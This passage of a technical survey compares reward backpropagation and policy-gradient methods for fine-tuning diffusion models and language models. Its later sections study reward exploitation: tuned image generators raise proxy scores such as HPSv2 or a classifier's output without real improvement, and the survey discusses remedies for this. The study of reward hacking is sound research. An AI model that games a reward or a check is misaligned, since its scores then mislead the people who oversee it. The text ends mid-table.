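The 48 minutes is the time to reach a score of 0.280. The untuned model starts at 0.274 on the training prompts, so reaching 0.280 covers only about a tenth of the improvement that AlignProp eventually made. If the target had been 0.300, DDPO would not have reached it within the 100 epochs, and the speed-up ratio would be undefined. A speed-up factor is therefore hard to interpret without the target score and the point where the slower method stops improving.

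People's judgements suggest that DDPO hardly improved the images in the HPSv2 experiment. In the same survey that favoured AlignProp over ReFL, people preferred AlignProp's images for quality 82% of the time over DDPO's and 79% of the time over the untuned model's. DDPO's aesthetic score of 7.18 is close to the 7.4 in the other comparison, so the DDPO code was probably working, but the settings may have been poorly suited to HPSv2.

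### Other differences between the runs

Reward backpropagation is far more sample-efficient in both comparisons, as expected from the variance argument. The size of the advantage is less certain.

According to Clark and colleagues, the original DDPO paper used a faulty implementation of the aesthetic reward. Kevin Black, the paper's first author, reran the experiments and sent them the corrected results. This made their comparison with DDPO fairer, but the DDPO curve and their own still come from different teams using different code.

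The aesthetic reward is also unusually easy because it ignores the prompt and is smooth, so steep slopes and jumps are unlikely to matter much here. The prompts were easy too, covering only a few dozen animals. Clark and colleagues used 160,000 images and eight hours on 16 chips when they tuned on HPSv2 with a much larger and more varied set of prompts. We can therefore infer little about how many queries a general-purpose model needs from the 250 queries it took to reach an aesthetic score of 7.4 on the animal prompts.

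Tuning effort is harder to assess. Researchers usually know their own method best and tune it more carefully than a baseline. DDPO is also no longer the strongest policy-gradient baseline. Later methods train with 10 sampling steps instead of 50, compare images within groups and assign credit to individual steps, so the ratios from 2023 probably overstate the current gap.

Perhaps most importantly, nobody kept the fine-tuned models at the same distance from the pretrained one. Clark and colleagues' models improved at first but eventually collapsed to producing very similar images with high rewards. A method that raises the reward quickly may also move the model away from the pretrained one quickly, and a plot of reward against queries doesn't show this. A fairer test would compare rewards at equal KL divergence, even though limiting the divergence slows both methods down.

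### One target for both families

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, give a more precise account of when each estimator works well. They start from the ideal tuned model, whose diffusion score is

s_ideal = s_pre + ∇v/α,

where s_pre is the pretrained model's score, v is the value function and α is the strength of the KL penalty. Diffusion models learn their scores by regression, and tuning can take the same form. Most methods, Lee and colleagues show, minimise a version of

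E[ C(t) · ‖ s_θ − ( s_pre + γ(t) · G ) ‖² ].

Here s_θ is the tuned model's score, G is an estimate of ∇v/α, and C(t) and γ(t) are weights that vary with the noise level. Some methods add a term that keeps the model close to its previous version. The formula covers DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO, ReFL, DRaFT and Adjoint Matching, among others. The most important difference between them is how they compute G.

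ReFL takes the reward gradient at the one-step clean estimate and divides it by α, up to a known scale factor. The resulting gradient estimate has low variance, but it has a large bias at high-noise steps because the clean estimate is blurry.

A policy gradient finishes the image before scoring it, so blur is not a problem. With K finished images that branch from the same partly noised sample, its estimate is

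G = S/(α·Ω) · (1/K) · Σ r(x_k) · ε_k,

where x_k is a finished image, ε_k is the noise that started its branch, S is the standard deviation of the noise in the step, and Ω is the distance the step's mean moves per unit change in the score. Lee and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased. Their proof draws the images from the ideal tuned model, whereas training has to draw them from the current one, so in practice the result is approximate.

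The price is variance, which is roughly (S/(α·Ω))²/K in each coordinate if the rewards have been normalised. The ratio S/Ω grows towards the end of sampling. For the stochastic sampler of Flow-GRPO with equal steps of length h,

S² = a² · h · t/(1 − t) and Ω = (1 + a²/2) · h · t/(1 − t),

so the variance is proportional to (1 − t)/t. This is 0.11 at t = 0.9, when the sample is mostly noise, and 9 at t = 0.1, when it is nearly clean. An equally precise estimate of the score at the later step would need 81 times as many branches. Late in the chain, a change in the score barely moves the sample, so a little randomness in the sample corresponds to a large error in the score.

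The two estimators therefore fail at opposite ends of the chain. Full backpropagation also avoids the blur, but it reintroduces the long product of Jacobians.

Designers had already chosen weights that compensate for these weaknesses, though not always for this reason. VGG-Flow, which uses reward gradients at one-step clean estimates, multiplies them by (1 − t)², so a gradient at t = 0.1 gets 81 times the weight of one at t = 0.9. Improved policy-gradient methods such as TempFlow-GRPO do the reverse, giving low-noise steps less weight.

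### A test in two dimensions

To measure the errors directly, Lee and colleagues built a problem whose value gradient they could calculate. The pretrained distribution consists of three equally likely Gaussian clusters at the corners of a triangle, and the reward is half the horizontal coordinate plus 3. With α = 1, the tilted distribution also has three clusters, but the right-hand one holds 79% of the probability and the left-hand one 4%. The value gradient at any noise level is the difference between the scores of the two distributions after adding that much noise to both.

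The reward gradient computed after one further denoising step was severely biased at high noise. The policy gradient from finished samples was unbiased but needed many more samples. Subtracting the average reward reduced the policy gradient's error without extra computation, as the theory of baselines predicts.

Denoising all the way before scoring removes the most bias, but with few samples it was often better to stop early and score an estimate of the clean output, especially for the policy gradient. That estimate averages over the possible endings, which removes much of the randomness and can make the total error smaller despite the added bias.

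When both estimators denoised equally far, the one that used reward gradients usually improved faster as the number of samples grew. In this comparison, Lee and colleagues differentiated the full denoising chain exactly, which is easy in two dimensions but hard for an image model.

The test is too simple to predict the gap for images. In the linear example from earlier, the policy gradient's relative variance is d + 1, which is 3 in the test's two dimensions and 16,385 on Stable Diffusion's compressed array, so the test greatly understates how much variance extra dimensions add. It also understates the problem with blur, because its reward is linear and the reward of an average therefore equals the average of the rewards. A real reward model can be unreliable on a blurry image.

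### Spending the computation where it helps

Lee and colleagues then redesigned two policy-gradient methods, TempFlow-GRPO and PCPO, and two methods that use reward gradients at one-step clean estimates, VGG-Flow and Residual ∇-DB. The table lists the main changes.

| Method | Model and reward | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| TempFlow-GRPO | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, aesthetic score | More branches at low-noise steps, none at the last |
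| TempFlow-GRPO | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | Branches only at the four noisiest steps |
| PCPO | Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2.1 | Four branches at every tenth step, instead of one at every step |
| VGG-Flow | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv2.1 | Reward gradient from the finished image, more weight on high-noise steps |
| Residual ∇-DB | Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2.1 | The same two changes |

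For the aesthetic score, the original TempFlow-GRPO used 6 branches at every step. The redesign used between 4 and 10, with more at lower noise levels, and dropped the last step because its estimates remained too noisy to be useful. It also changed the clipping rule, which had suppressed low-noise steps more than others. The reward rose faster, and at a given reward the model had drifted about as far from the pretrained one as it had with the original method.

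For GenEval, the redesign did the opposite and put all its branches on the noisiest steps, because details such as whether an image contains two cups or three are mostly determined early. It scored 0.97, the same as TempFlow-GRPO, with an estimated fifth of the training compute.

That factor of five is less certain than the score. Lee and colleagues did not rerun TempFlow-GRPO on GenEval, so they read its progress from a published graph and estimated its hours from the time per training step. They also could not compare how far the two models had moved from the pretrained one. Their reported hours exclude the time spent computing GenEval scores. This probably does not favor the redesign, because it scores 30 images per starting noise, while six branches at every step would produce nearly twice as many.

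Among other measures, CLIPScore (how well an image matches its prompt) rose from 0.289 to 0.316, while PickScore fell from 22.67 to 22.28. Lee and colleagues attribute the fall to GenEval, which gives higher scores to simple images that an object detector can easily recognise.

The changes to VGG-Flow and Residual ∇-DB address the bias at high noise. Earlier tests of such methods had mostly used aesthetic rewards, or prompts with few requirements for an image's content. When Lee and colleagues tuned on HPSv2.1 with GenEval's training prompts, the original designs did much worse. The redesigns compute the reward gradient once, on the finished image, and use it as the direction of improvement at earlier steps without backpropagating it through the chain. This only approximates the true gradient, but the reward rose substantially faster. Giving the old gradients similar weights did not produce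 the same improvement, so the new gradients themselves helped.

Both methods also included a small extra network meant to correct the bias of the one-step estimate. Its output was negligible. Training had pushed it towards zero at the end of the chain and given it little guidance elsewhere. With this network, VGG-Flow needed about twice the memory but achieved a slightly better balance between reward and drift in one experiment.

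### Few direct comparisons since 2023

Lee and colleagues compare each redesign only with a method from its own family. Their results show how to make policy gradients or reward gradients more efficient, but not which family is more efficient for the same task. Wang and colleagues likewise compare their methods with others that backpropagate the reward. Few recent studies seem to run both families on the same model and reward with the same budget.

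The training settings in *Reward Score Matching* show why results from separate experiments cannot replace a direct comparison. The redesigned VGG-Flow generated 32 images per epoch for 200 epochs, or 6,400 in all. The GenEval run started from 192 noise arrays per epoch and finished 30 branches from each. Over 420 epochs, that is about 2.4 million scored images, nearly 400 times as many. But the VGG-Flow run raised a smooth preference score, while the GenEval run raised a rule-based score, which has no useful gradient, from 0.63 to 0.97.

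## Rewards and generators without a usable gradient

Reward backpropagation needs an unbroken chain of derivatives from the reward to the model's weights. The chain breaks when the reward comes from a program, a count, a simulator or a person's judgment. It also breaks inside the generator if the model produces discrete tokens, as language models do. Even when the reward has a gradient, it is useless in practice if it is close to zero or points in an unhelpful direction. There are ways around all of these obstacles, but most of them replace the original objective with a slightly different one.

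### Rewriting the reward

Black and colleagues' reward for small JPEG files has no useful derivative, because a file size is a whole number of bytes. Clark and colleagues pursued the same goal with gradients by writing JPEG compression and decompression in a deep learning library that can differentiate them. Their reward is

r(x) = −‖x − d(c(x))‖²,

where c compresses the image and d decompresses it. An image that survives compression unchanged gets the highest possible score, zero. The tuned model produced simple pictures with plain backgrounds, and reversing the sign of the reward produced busy ones full of fine detail.

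Low reconstruction error does not always mean a small file, though. A detailed photograph that has already been through JPEG once loses almost nothing the second time, but its file is still large, so it would get a high score under the new reward but not under the old one. The two measures usually agree because both depend on the amount of fine detail, and the tuned model did learn to make simple images.

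Counts can be made differentiable in a similar way. Clark and colleagues used OWL-ViT, an object detector that takes text queries and returns boxes with confidence scores. They added up the scores instead of counting the boxes, and included the boxes' areas. Before tuning, most of the model's pictures of a farmers' market had people in the background. After the model was tuned to minimise the score for people, the pictures contained only vegetables. Maximising the score for strawberries added them to a bowl of fruit. A sum of scores suits requests for "none" or "more" better than a request for exactly three, because two doubtful detections can add up to as much as one certain detection.

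### Rewards that are almost flat

A smooth reward can still have a gradient too small to use. For example, a classifier might turn an internal score s into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). At s = −10, both p and its derivative, p(1 − p), are about 0.00005, so the gradient provides little signal for improving an image that scores very poorly. The derivative of log p is 1 − p, which is almost 1 at the same point.

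In an experiment with adversarial examples, Clark and colleagues used the log-probability as the reward to tune a model so that a standard image classifier would label its pictures of a mouse, a dog or a bear as a cat. Taking the logarithm can change which model scores best. For example, the classifier might assign the cat label a probability of 0.98 for half of one model's images and 0.02 for the other half, but 0.30 for all of another model's images. The first model has the higher average probability (0.50 against 0.30), but the second has the higher average log-probability (−1.20 against −1.97) because the logarithm falls steeply as the probability approaches zero.

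A strong gradient may also produce unintended results. In the same experiment, the animals acquired cat-like textures but mostly kept their original shapes. Clark and colleagues concluded that the classifier relies on texture. Changing the texture was the easiest way to raise the score, so following the gradient did that instead of producing a cat.

### Learning a substitute for the reward

If the reward can't be rewritten in a differentiable form, one can train a network to approximate it and differentiate the network instead. Whether this is wise depends on what is known about the reward. The table summarises Uehara and colleagues' advice.

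| Reward | Typical case | Main concern | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and differentiable | Image preference models | Computation and memory | Reward backpropagation, or PPO if memory is short |
| Accurate but black-box | Scientific simulations | Computation and memory | PPO or reward-weighted regression |
| Unknown | Laboratory measurements | Number of measurements, and errors away from the data | Learn a reward and limit how far the model moves |

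Image rewards only partly belong in the top row. PickScore and HPSv2 are networks fitted to a limited set of human choices, so the concerns in the bottom row apply to them too.

A differentiable substitute for a black-box reward may be worse than the original because it can't use knowledge that comes from non-differentiable steps. Uehara and colleagues give the example of molecular fingerprints, features that chemists compute from a molecule's structure. A simple network can predict a molecule's properties accurately from its fingerprint, but computing the fingerprint is not differentiable. A substitute that takes the molecule directly as input has a gradient, but it must learn from data what the fingerprint would have provided.

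The more general danger is that the substitute is accurate only near the data. Suppose the true reward is 4x − x², which peaks at x = 2 with a value of 4, and all the measurements lie between x = 0 and x = 1. The best-fitting straight line over that range is 3x + 1/6. It is never wrong by more than 1/6 within the range, so further measurements there would make it look like a good model. But its slope is 3 everywhere, so an optimiser that follows it keeps increasing x indefinitely, even beyond x = 2, where the true gradient is negative. At x = 5 the line predicts a reward of about 15, while the true reward is −5.

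Conservative fine-tuning lowers the learned reward wherever the data are thin. Uehara and colleagues mention penalty terms and bootstrapping, in which one fits several networks to resampled data and uses their disagreement to estimate uncertainty. In the example, one could subtract λ(x − 1)² from the fitted line when x is greater than 1, which moves the best point to x = 1 + 3/(2λ). With λ = 1.5 this is x = 2, the true optimum. A weak penalty of λ = 0.5 leads to x = 4, where the true reward is zero, and a strong one of λ = 5 leads to x = 1.3, where the true reward is 3.5. The strong penalty loses less reward than the weak one here, but one cannot tell from the fitted line which λ to choose.

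A KL penalty instead keeps samples close to those of the pretrained model rather than to the reward data. It therefore protects against extrapolation only to the extent that the pretrained model's samples resemble those that people or instruments have scored.

If new measurements are possible, fine-tuning can explore samples whose reward is uncertain. Uehara and colleagues describe a laboratory procedure that repeatedly measures samples from the current model, refits the learned reward, and fine-tunes the model on that reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus leads the model to generate samples whose learned reward may be too high, and the next round of measurements corrects those errors. Fine-tuning can query the learned reward any number of times without another experiment, but the laboratory measures some samples that turn out to be poor.

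### Working with few human labels

Human judgement is slow and expensive to collect, and it has no derivative. *HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a policy gradient to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 with only about 500 to 1,200 labels per task. In each round, a person marks a batch of images as good or bad and picks the best one. A small network then learns a space in which the good images lie near the best one and the bad images lie further away. Each image's reward is its similarity to the best image, measured in this space, and DDPO updates the model with this reward. The next batch starts from noise arrays close to those that produced good images.

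After tuning on 1,152 labels, 34.2% of the images for the prompt "1 hand" showed a normal hand, up from 11.9%. D3PO, an earlier method that trains directly on human feedback without a reward model, reached 33.3% with about 5,000 labels. Hiranaka and colleagues took that figure from the D3PO paper, so different people probably judged the hands. On four other prompts, tuning on 512 labels raised the success rate from around 40% to between 75% and 99.5%. The person who labelled the training images also judged the results, and each run tuned the model for a single prompt. For one of the four prompts, a view of mountains from a train window, the untuned model reached 94% when GPT-4 rewrote the prompt.

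On a prompt about a narcissus and its reflection, the success rate was 91% when the similarity reward turned labels into graded scores and 78% when good images received 1 and bad ones 0.

The similarity reward comes from a smooth network, so it has a gradient that Hiranaka and colleagues could have backpropagated. A policy gradient was probably safer because it uses the reward's values only on the images that the person has just labelled, which are also the images that trained the network. A reward gradient describes how the score changes as an image moves away from these examples, and a hundred or so labels provide very little information about that.

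### Why sampling a token blocks the derivative

Language models add another obstacle because they write text by sampling one token at a time, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the network computes a number called a logit for every token, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the sampler draws one token. The pathwise estimator keeps the sampler's random numbers fixed and changes the weights slightly. The token almost always stays the same, so the derivative is zero. Occasionally the token changes and the reward jumps, but the pathwise estimate misses these jumps, as it did with the step function earlier.

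He and Wu (2026) prove in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* that no general correction exists. A pathwise estimator multiplies the reward's slope at the sampled value by some weight. If a smooth reward has a narrow bump that peaks exactly at one of the possible values, and is zero around all the others, its slope is zero at every value the sampler can produce, so the estimate is zero whatever the weight. Yet making the value at the peak more probable raises the expected reward, because the reward is higher there than at the other values, and the slopes at these values do not determine that difference.

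### A three-token example

Suppose a model generates token A, B or C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the rewards are 1, 0 and 3. The expected reward is 1.1. Raising a token's logit changes the expected reward at the rate p · (r − 1.1), where p and r are that token's probability and reward. This rate is −0.05 for A, −0.33 for B and 0.38 for C, so tuning should make C more likely.

The Gumbel-softmax method starts from an exact way of drawing the token. It adds a random number g from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to each logit z and picks the token with the largest total. It then replaces this hard choice with a smooth mixture:

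y_i = exp((z_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((z_j + g_j)/τ).

Lowering the temperature τ brings the mixture closer to a single token. If the random numbers for A, B and C are 0.2, 0.1 and 1.4, C has the largest total. The mixture is then 35% A, 19% B and 46% C at τ = 1, and 6% A and 94% C at τ = 0.1. The mixture has a derivative with respect to the logits, but the reward model scores a blend of tokens that never occurs in real text, which is one source of bias.

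Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but makes the gradient erratic. At τ = 0.01, the derivative of C's share with respect to its own logit is almost zero for this draw, but if two tokens are almost tied, it is about 25. Most draws contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and a few contribute a lot. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes this as low bias with high variance. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) finds the same pattern in a relaxation built from a diffusion process, where shrinking the noise produces large, nearly constant regions with sharp boundaries.

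A straight-through estimator gives the reward model a real token in the forward pass and uses a smooth derivative in the backward pass. The derivative can come from the Gumbel-softmax mixture or, in the simplest version, from the generator's token probabilities. The reward is correct, but the gradient is still biased unless the reward model is linear in the token weights.

The table shows the average gradient from the simplest version for two reward models. The linear model computes y_A + 3y_C, and the curved model computes y_A² + 3y_C². Both give rewards of exactly 1, 0 and 3 for the real tokens.

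| Average gradient for the logit of | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, for either reward model | −0.05 | −0.33 | 0.38 |
| Straight-through, linear reward model | −0.05 | −0.33 | 0.38 |
| Straight-through, curved reward model | 0.13 | −0.22 | 0.09 |

With the curved reward model, the estimator raises A's logit more than C's, even though A is worse than average and C is the best token. More samples would not help, because these values are already averages. More training data for the reward model would not help either, since both versions of the model already fit every real token perfectly. A policy gradient depends only on the rewards of real tokens, so its average is exact with either version.

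### Exact for simple rewards only

Given their impossibility result, He and Wu require a weight to give the exact gradient only for polynomials up to a chosen degree. Of the weights that meet this requirement, their method, Fini, chooses the one with the smallest mean square, which also has the lowest variance.

For a Poisson-distributed count k with mean m, parameterized by log m, the degree-two weight is (k + m)/2. The estimate multiplies this weight by the reward's slope at k. For the reward k², the estimate averages 2m² + m, which is the true gradient. For k³, the average is too high by m/2, so at m = 1 it is 10.5 instead of 10.

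He and Wu tested Fini on models with hidden counts. On simulated recordings of nerve cells, where a higher score means a better fit, Fini scored −330.6, the same as a tuned method designed for Poisson variables. Gumbel-softmax scored −331.9 and the policy-gradient estimator −333.2, so a small bias did less harm here than high variance. Fini needs no temperature and was the fastest method in their timing tests. Raising the degree did not always help, because the weight can become more variable.

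None of these experiments involved language models, and the method's main advantage does not carry over to them. A polynomial in k makes sense for counts because they have an order, but the numbering of tokens in a vocabulary is arbitrary. If each token instead gets its own coordinate, as in the three-token example, the degree-two version matches an earlier estimator. ReinMax, an older refinement of straight-through estimation, is also exact for quadratic rewards and would correct the last row of the table. Neither method has any guarantee for a large reward network, which is not quadratic.

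### Differentiable rewards for speech and text

Speech generation suits these relaxations well. In many systems, a language model generates speech tokens and later networks turn them into sound. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (2025) avoids the later networks by training a speech recogniser to read the tokens directly. The reward is the recogniser's log-probability for the intended text, and Gumbel-softmax carries its gradient back to the language model. *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) describes the version that passes hard tokens forward. *CosyVoice 3* (2025), a larger speech system, adds a KL penalty and further rewards for qualities such as emotion.

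*RRPO* (2025) describes DiffRO's gradients as low in variance but finds that the method is prone to exploiting the reward model. It therefore makes the reward model more robust before tuning against it.

For ordinary text, *GRADE* (Nel, 2026) proposes replacing PPO with backpropagation through Gumbel-softmax, including a straight-through version, because policy gradients have high variance and require careful tuning. A related approach for image generators that use discrete tokens feeds the reward model an average of the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside a network), weighted by the tokens' probabilities. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) argues that this works well for one-step generators because they usually put nearly all the probability on one token, so the average is close to a real embedding. It describes the variance of policy gradients as prohibitive for images made of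 hundreds or thousands of tokens.

Language models often have several plausible next words, which makes the mixture less like any real token. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) trains language models that reason with such mixtures, though it uses a policy gradient. Training was stable at a temperature of 0.1 but collapsed at 0.25. The paper attributes the collapse to mixtures that fall outside the range of embeddings the model saw in pretraining.

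### Verifiable rewards

Much of the training of language models on mathematics and programming uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer or runs the code against tests. Neither the checker nor the sampling of tokens has a usable gradient. Backpropagating the reward would require replacing the accurate checker with a learned approximation and each sampled token with a mixture of possible tokens. The gradient for each token would also have to pass through every later token, because each token depends on those before it.

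Policy gradients don't require differentiating through the reward or the sampling process. *GradAlign* (2026) proves that the policy gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected accuracy when rewards are 0 or 1, samples come from the current policy, and there is no normalisation, clipping or KL penalty. Variance remains a problem, which *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) addresses by using the expected reward for each prompt as the baseline.

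A reward model for text, by contrast, does have gradients. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the usual construction, a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that computes a single number. One can differentiate that number with respect to the embedding of every token in the text. Tuning on such a model with a policy gradient would therefore seem wasteful, as Clark and colleagues argue for images.

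The difficulty is that a token can't be moved a small distance along the gradient, as an image can, but only exchanged for another token. The gradient predicts the effect of an exchange by extending the slope at the old token to the new one. In the three-token example, replacing A with C raises the reward by 2. The linear reward model's gradient at A predicts this correctly, but the curved model's gradient predicts a fall of 2. In practice, a mixture of the generator's tokens is also a meaningful input to the reward model only if both models use the same vocabulary.

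The gradient may still be a useful guide if something else checks the result. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, use it during generation, without changing the weights, and intervene only where the model is uncertain about the next token. For fine-tuning, the choice to use reward gradients depends on whether their bias does less harm than the variance of a policy gradient. The speech systems suggest that it sometimes does, at least when the reward model takes the generator's own tokens as input.

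## Exploitation of the reward model

A preference score such as HPSv2 only approximates what people like, so tuning can raise the score without improving the images. This is reward exploitation, which many papers call reward hacking or over-optimisation. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) defines a proxy reward as hackable if some model that maximises it has a lower true reward than the pretrained model. Under this strict definition, tuning that improves the model by less than the proxy suggests does not count as hacking.

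The true reward normally rises less than the proxy reward, even when the proxy's errors are harmless. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) considers a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the true reward and the noise have equal variance, samples that score 2 points above the proxy's mean have an expected true reward only 1 point above its mean. The expected true reward still rises whenever the proxy does. If the true reward falls while the proxy rises, the errors must be more harmful, such as high scores for a feature that people dislike in large amounts.

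Nobody can measure the true reward throughout training, so researchers check whether a held-out reward or human ratings fall while the proxy rises. A held-out reward can miss flaws that it shares with the proxy, and it can also give a false alarm, because the two rewards may favour different styles. When Clark and colleagues tuned on PickScore with DRaFT-1, the HPSv2 score rose by 0.018, whereas it rose by 0.077 when they tuned on HPSv2 itself. Some of that gap may be exploitation, but HPSv2 also gives high scores to colourful images that look less like photographs.

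### Why gradients might exploit more

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a hypothesis from earlier work that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to exploitation because they use reward gradients directly. One can set out the argument in three premises:

1. **A reward model has directions that raise its score without raising quality.** Its training data cover only a small part of the space of possible images and leave many directions unconstrained. Image classifiers have the same weakness, since an invisible change to the pixels can change the label.
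2. **The reward gradient points partly along these directions.** Write the reward as r = q + e, where q is the true quality and e is the model's error. Then ∇r = ∇q + ∇e, so a step along the gradient follows the error as well as the quality.
3. **A random step of the same length gains about √d times less.** The gain from a small step is the length of the step times the length of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between them. For a random direction, that cosine is typically about 1/√d, or 1/128 for Stable Diffusion's compressed array, as in the linear example.

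Suppose the error has a slope of 0.01 in each of the 16,384 coordinates. Moving every coordinate by 0.01 in the direction of its slope raises the score by 1.64 without improving quality. Moving each one by 0.01 in a random direction typically raises or lowers the score by only 0.013. Random search would almost never find the right combination of directions, but a single backward pass computes it, so the gradient is good at finding flaws for the same reason that it is efficient.

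### The objection from the shared objective

The premises are plausible, but they don't imply that a policy gradient ends up exploiting the reward less. The factor of 128 applies to true quality as well as to error, so random steps don't separate the two any better. A policy-gradient method also averages many random steps, weighted by their rewards, and the average points along the same gradient, as integration by parts showed earlier. Given enough queries, it should reach the same flaws, though following the reward gradient directly may reach them sooner.

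Speed still matters in practice, because within a fixed number of updates only the faster method may reach the reward model's flaws. But if the methods differ only in speed, both runs should show the same amount of exploitation when stopped at the same proxy reward.

### A reward with a ripple

The two estimators agree on average only if they use the same noise, and the methods built on them often use different samplers. To see why this matters, take a single coordinate x whose true quality is x itself, and a reward model with a small ripple:

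r(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x).

The ripple changes the score by at most 0.01, but its slope is 10 · cos(1000x). The reward's slope therefore varies between −9 and 11, while the true slope is 1.

Suppose first that the sampler adds Gaussian noise of size 0.01 after the network's last call, so that x = θ + 0.01ε. The ripple repeats every 0.006, so the noise spreads x over several crests and troughs, which cancel. The expected reward is

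E[ r(x) ] = θ + 0.01 · exp(−50) · sin(1000θ).

The factor exp(−50) is about 2 · 10⁻²², so the expected gradient is 1 for both estimators. Individual pathwise estimates still have a variance of about 50, compared with 2.5 for a policy gradient that uses θ as its baseline. Reward backpropagation needs a larger batch here, but its errors average out.

If the last step adds no noise, x equals θ and the reward gradient is 1 + 10 · cos(1000θ), most of which comes from the ripple. A single ripple adds little to the score, but if each of 16,384 coordinates has its own, moving every coordinate to the nearest crest adds about 164 points, and no coordinate has to move by more than about 0.003. A real generator could probably achieve only part of this gain, because the same weights produce every image.

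Noise added earlier in the chain gives less protection against exploitation than noise added after the network's last call, which the network cannot correct for. Later network calls take the earlier noise as part of their input, so fine-tuning can train the network to correct for it and still place each image near a peak in the reward model's score. The same is true of the starting noise.

How vulnerable a method is to such flaws therefore depends on which steps the sampler adds noise at, as well as on the estimator. Clark and colleagues used a sampler that adds no noise after the start, which leaves any ripple intact. They obtained similar results with a stochastic sampler, but such samplers usually add no noise at the last step either. Policy-gradient methods need noise at every step they train. With ten equal steps, Flow-GRPO's formula sets the noise at the last step to about 0.07, many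 times the amount needed to erase this ripple.

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, looked for this kind of steepness in real reward models. They measured how much the score drops when an image moves a small distance ρ against the reward gradient:

sharpness = r(x) − r(x − ρ · ∇r/|∇r|), averaged over images.

When Stable Diffusion 1.5 was tuned on HPSv2 with DRaFT-K, higher sharpness went with lower scores on two held-out rewards, with a correlation of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. These correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate.

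Kim and Sim's intervention is more convincing. They replaced the reward with an estimate of the lowest score within distance ρ of the image, so a narrow peak no longer earns a high reward. They also applied a similar worst-case change to the generator's weights. Each change reduced exploitation, and combining them reduced it further. With DRaFT-LV, the original reward raised HPSv2.1 but lowered other scores, while the flattened reward raised all of them. Kim and Sim took the idea from randomised smoothing, which protects a classifier by averaging its output over Gaussian noise, much as last-step noise removes the ripple.

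### Exploitation with reward gradients

When Clark and colleagues trained a model for too long on the reversed JPEG reward, harsh texture filled the images until their subjects were hard to recognise, and one octopus had more than eight arms. This reward is an exact formula that measures fine detail and ignores what the image should show, so the flaws did not come from errors in a learned reward model.

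Learned rewards led to similar results. With CLIP similarity as the reward, CLIP scores rose but image quality declined after many training steps. A model tuned on preference scores added detail even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. The animals with cat-like textures, described earlier, scored well with a classifier in the same superficial way.

Clark and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse to near-identical images under the aesthetic predictor by using dropout, which switches off a random part of the predictor at each query. The collapse occurred even with 95% dropout. Because each query uses a different version of the predictor, irregularities specific to one version should mostly average out, so the failure suggests that all the versions share a broad preference.

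Clark and colleagues consider efficient exploitation useful because quickly finding the gap between a reward and the intended result helps developers correct the reward.

*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the exploitation to training on late steps. These steps mostly determine colour and texture, where popular reward models have known biases. According to the paper, HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore favours purple images and ImageReward favours overexposed ones.

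In one experiment, FLUX.1-dev was tuned on PickScore in three ways: using only the noisiest quarter of the noise levels, only the cleanest quarter, or all of them. For each of 200 prompts, annotators marked the worst of the three resulting images if it was too saturated, too smooth or short of detail. Training on the cleanest quarter produced the most marked images, and training on all levels also produced a considerable number. Because annotators marked only the worst of each three, the counts rank the three options but do not measure how bad each one was.

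Their first remedy, Direct-Align, makes training on high-noise steps practical. It takes a finished image x(0) and adds known noise n, giving x(t) = a · x(0) + s · n, where a and s are fixed numbers for that noise level. The program then removes most of the noise using its record of n, and uses the network's prediction n_θ for only a small portion, δ. The reward model scores

[ x(t) − δ · n_θ − (s − δ) · n ] / a = x(0) + (δ/a) · (n − n_θ).

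Direct-Align's reconstruction differs from the finished image only by a scaled-down version of the network's prediction error. The reward model therefore receives a nearly clean image even when the sample is very noisy, and the gradient passes through one network call. The method also gives less weight to late steps.

The second remedy scores the same image against two versions of the prompt, one with a desired term such as "realistic photo" and one with an unwanted term such as "CG render", and uses the difference as the reward. If a reddish tint adds 0.02 to both scores, the difference stays the same, so tuning does not reinforce the tint. A bias cancels only to the extent that it affects both scores equally. The full method, semantic relative preference optimisation (SRPO), combines both remedies.

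Ten trained annotators and three experts rated images for 500 prompts, with five ratings per prompt. They rated 5.3% of the untuned model's images excellent overall, compared with 3.9% for Direct-Align with the ordinary HPSv2.1 reward and 29.4% for SRPO. For realism, the shares rated excellent were 8.2%, 5.9% and 38.9%, respectively.

These results only partly support the diagnosis. Moving training towards early steps was not enough to prevent exploitation, since Direct-Align alone did worse than no tuning. Most of the improvement came from the new reward, which also explicitly includes realism as a goal, so the gain reflects a better-chosen goal as well as less exploitation. SRPO's HPSv2.1 score was 0.289, the same as before tuning, so a developer who relied on that score would have missed the improvement.

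### Exploitation without reward gradients

Training with policy gradients also leads to reward exploitation, even when the reward has no usable gradient. He et al. tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO on two rule-based rewards, the accuracy of rendered text and GenEval, for 600 and 2,000 steps respectively. They compared training without a KL penalty, training with an ordinary KL penalty, and their own method, GARDO. They held out two other rewards, PickScore and HPSv3, from training.

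| Reward | Training | Proxy reward | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy | Untuned | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 |
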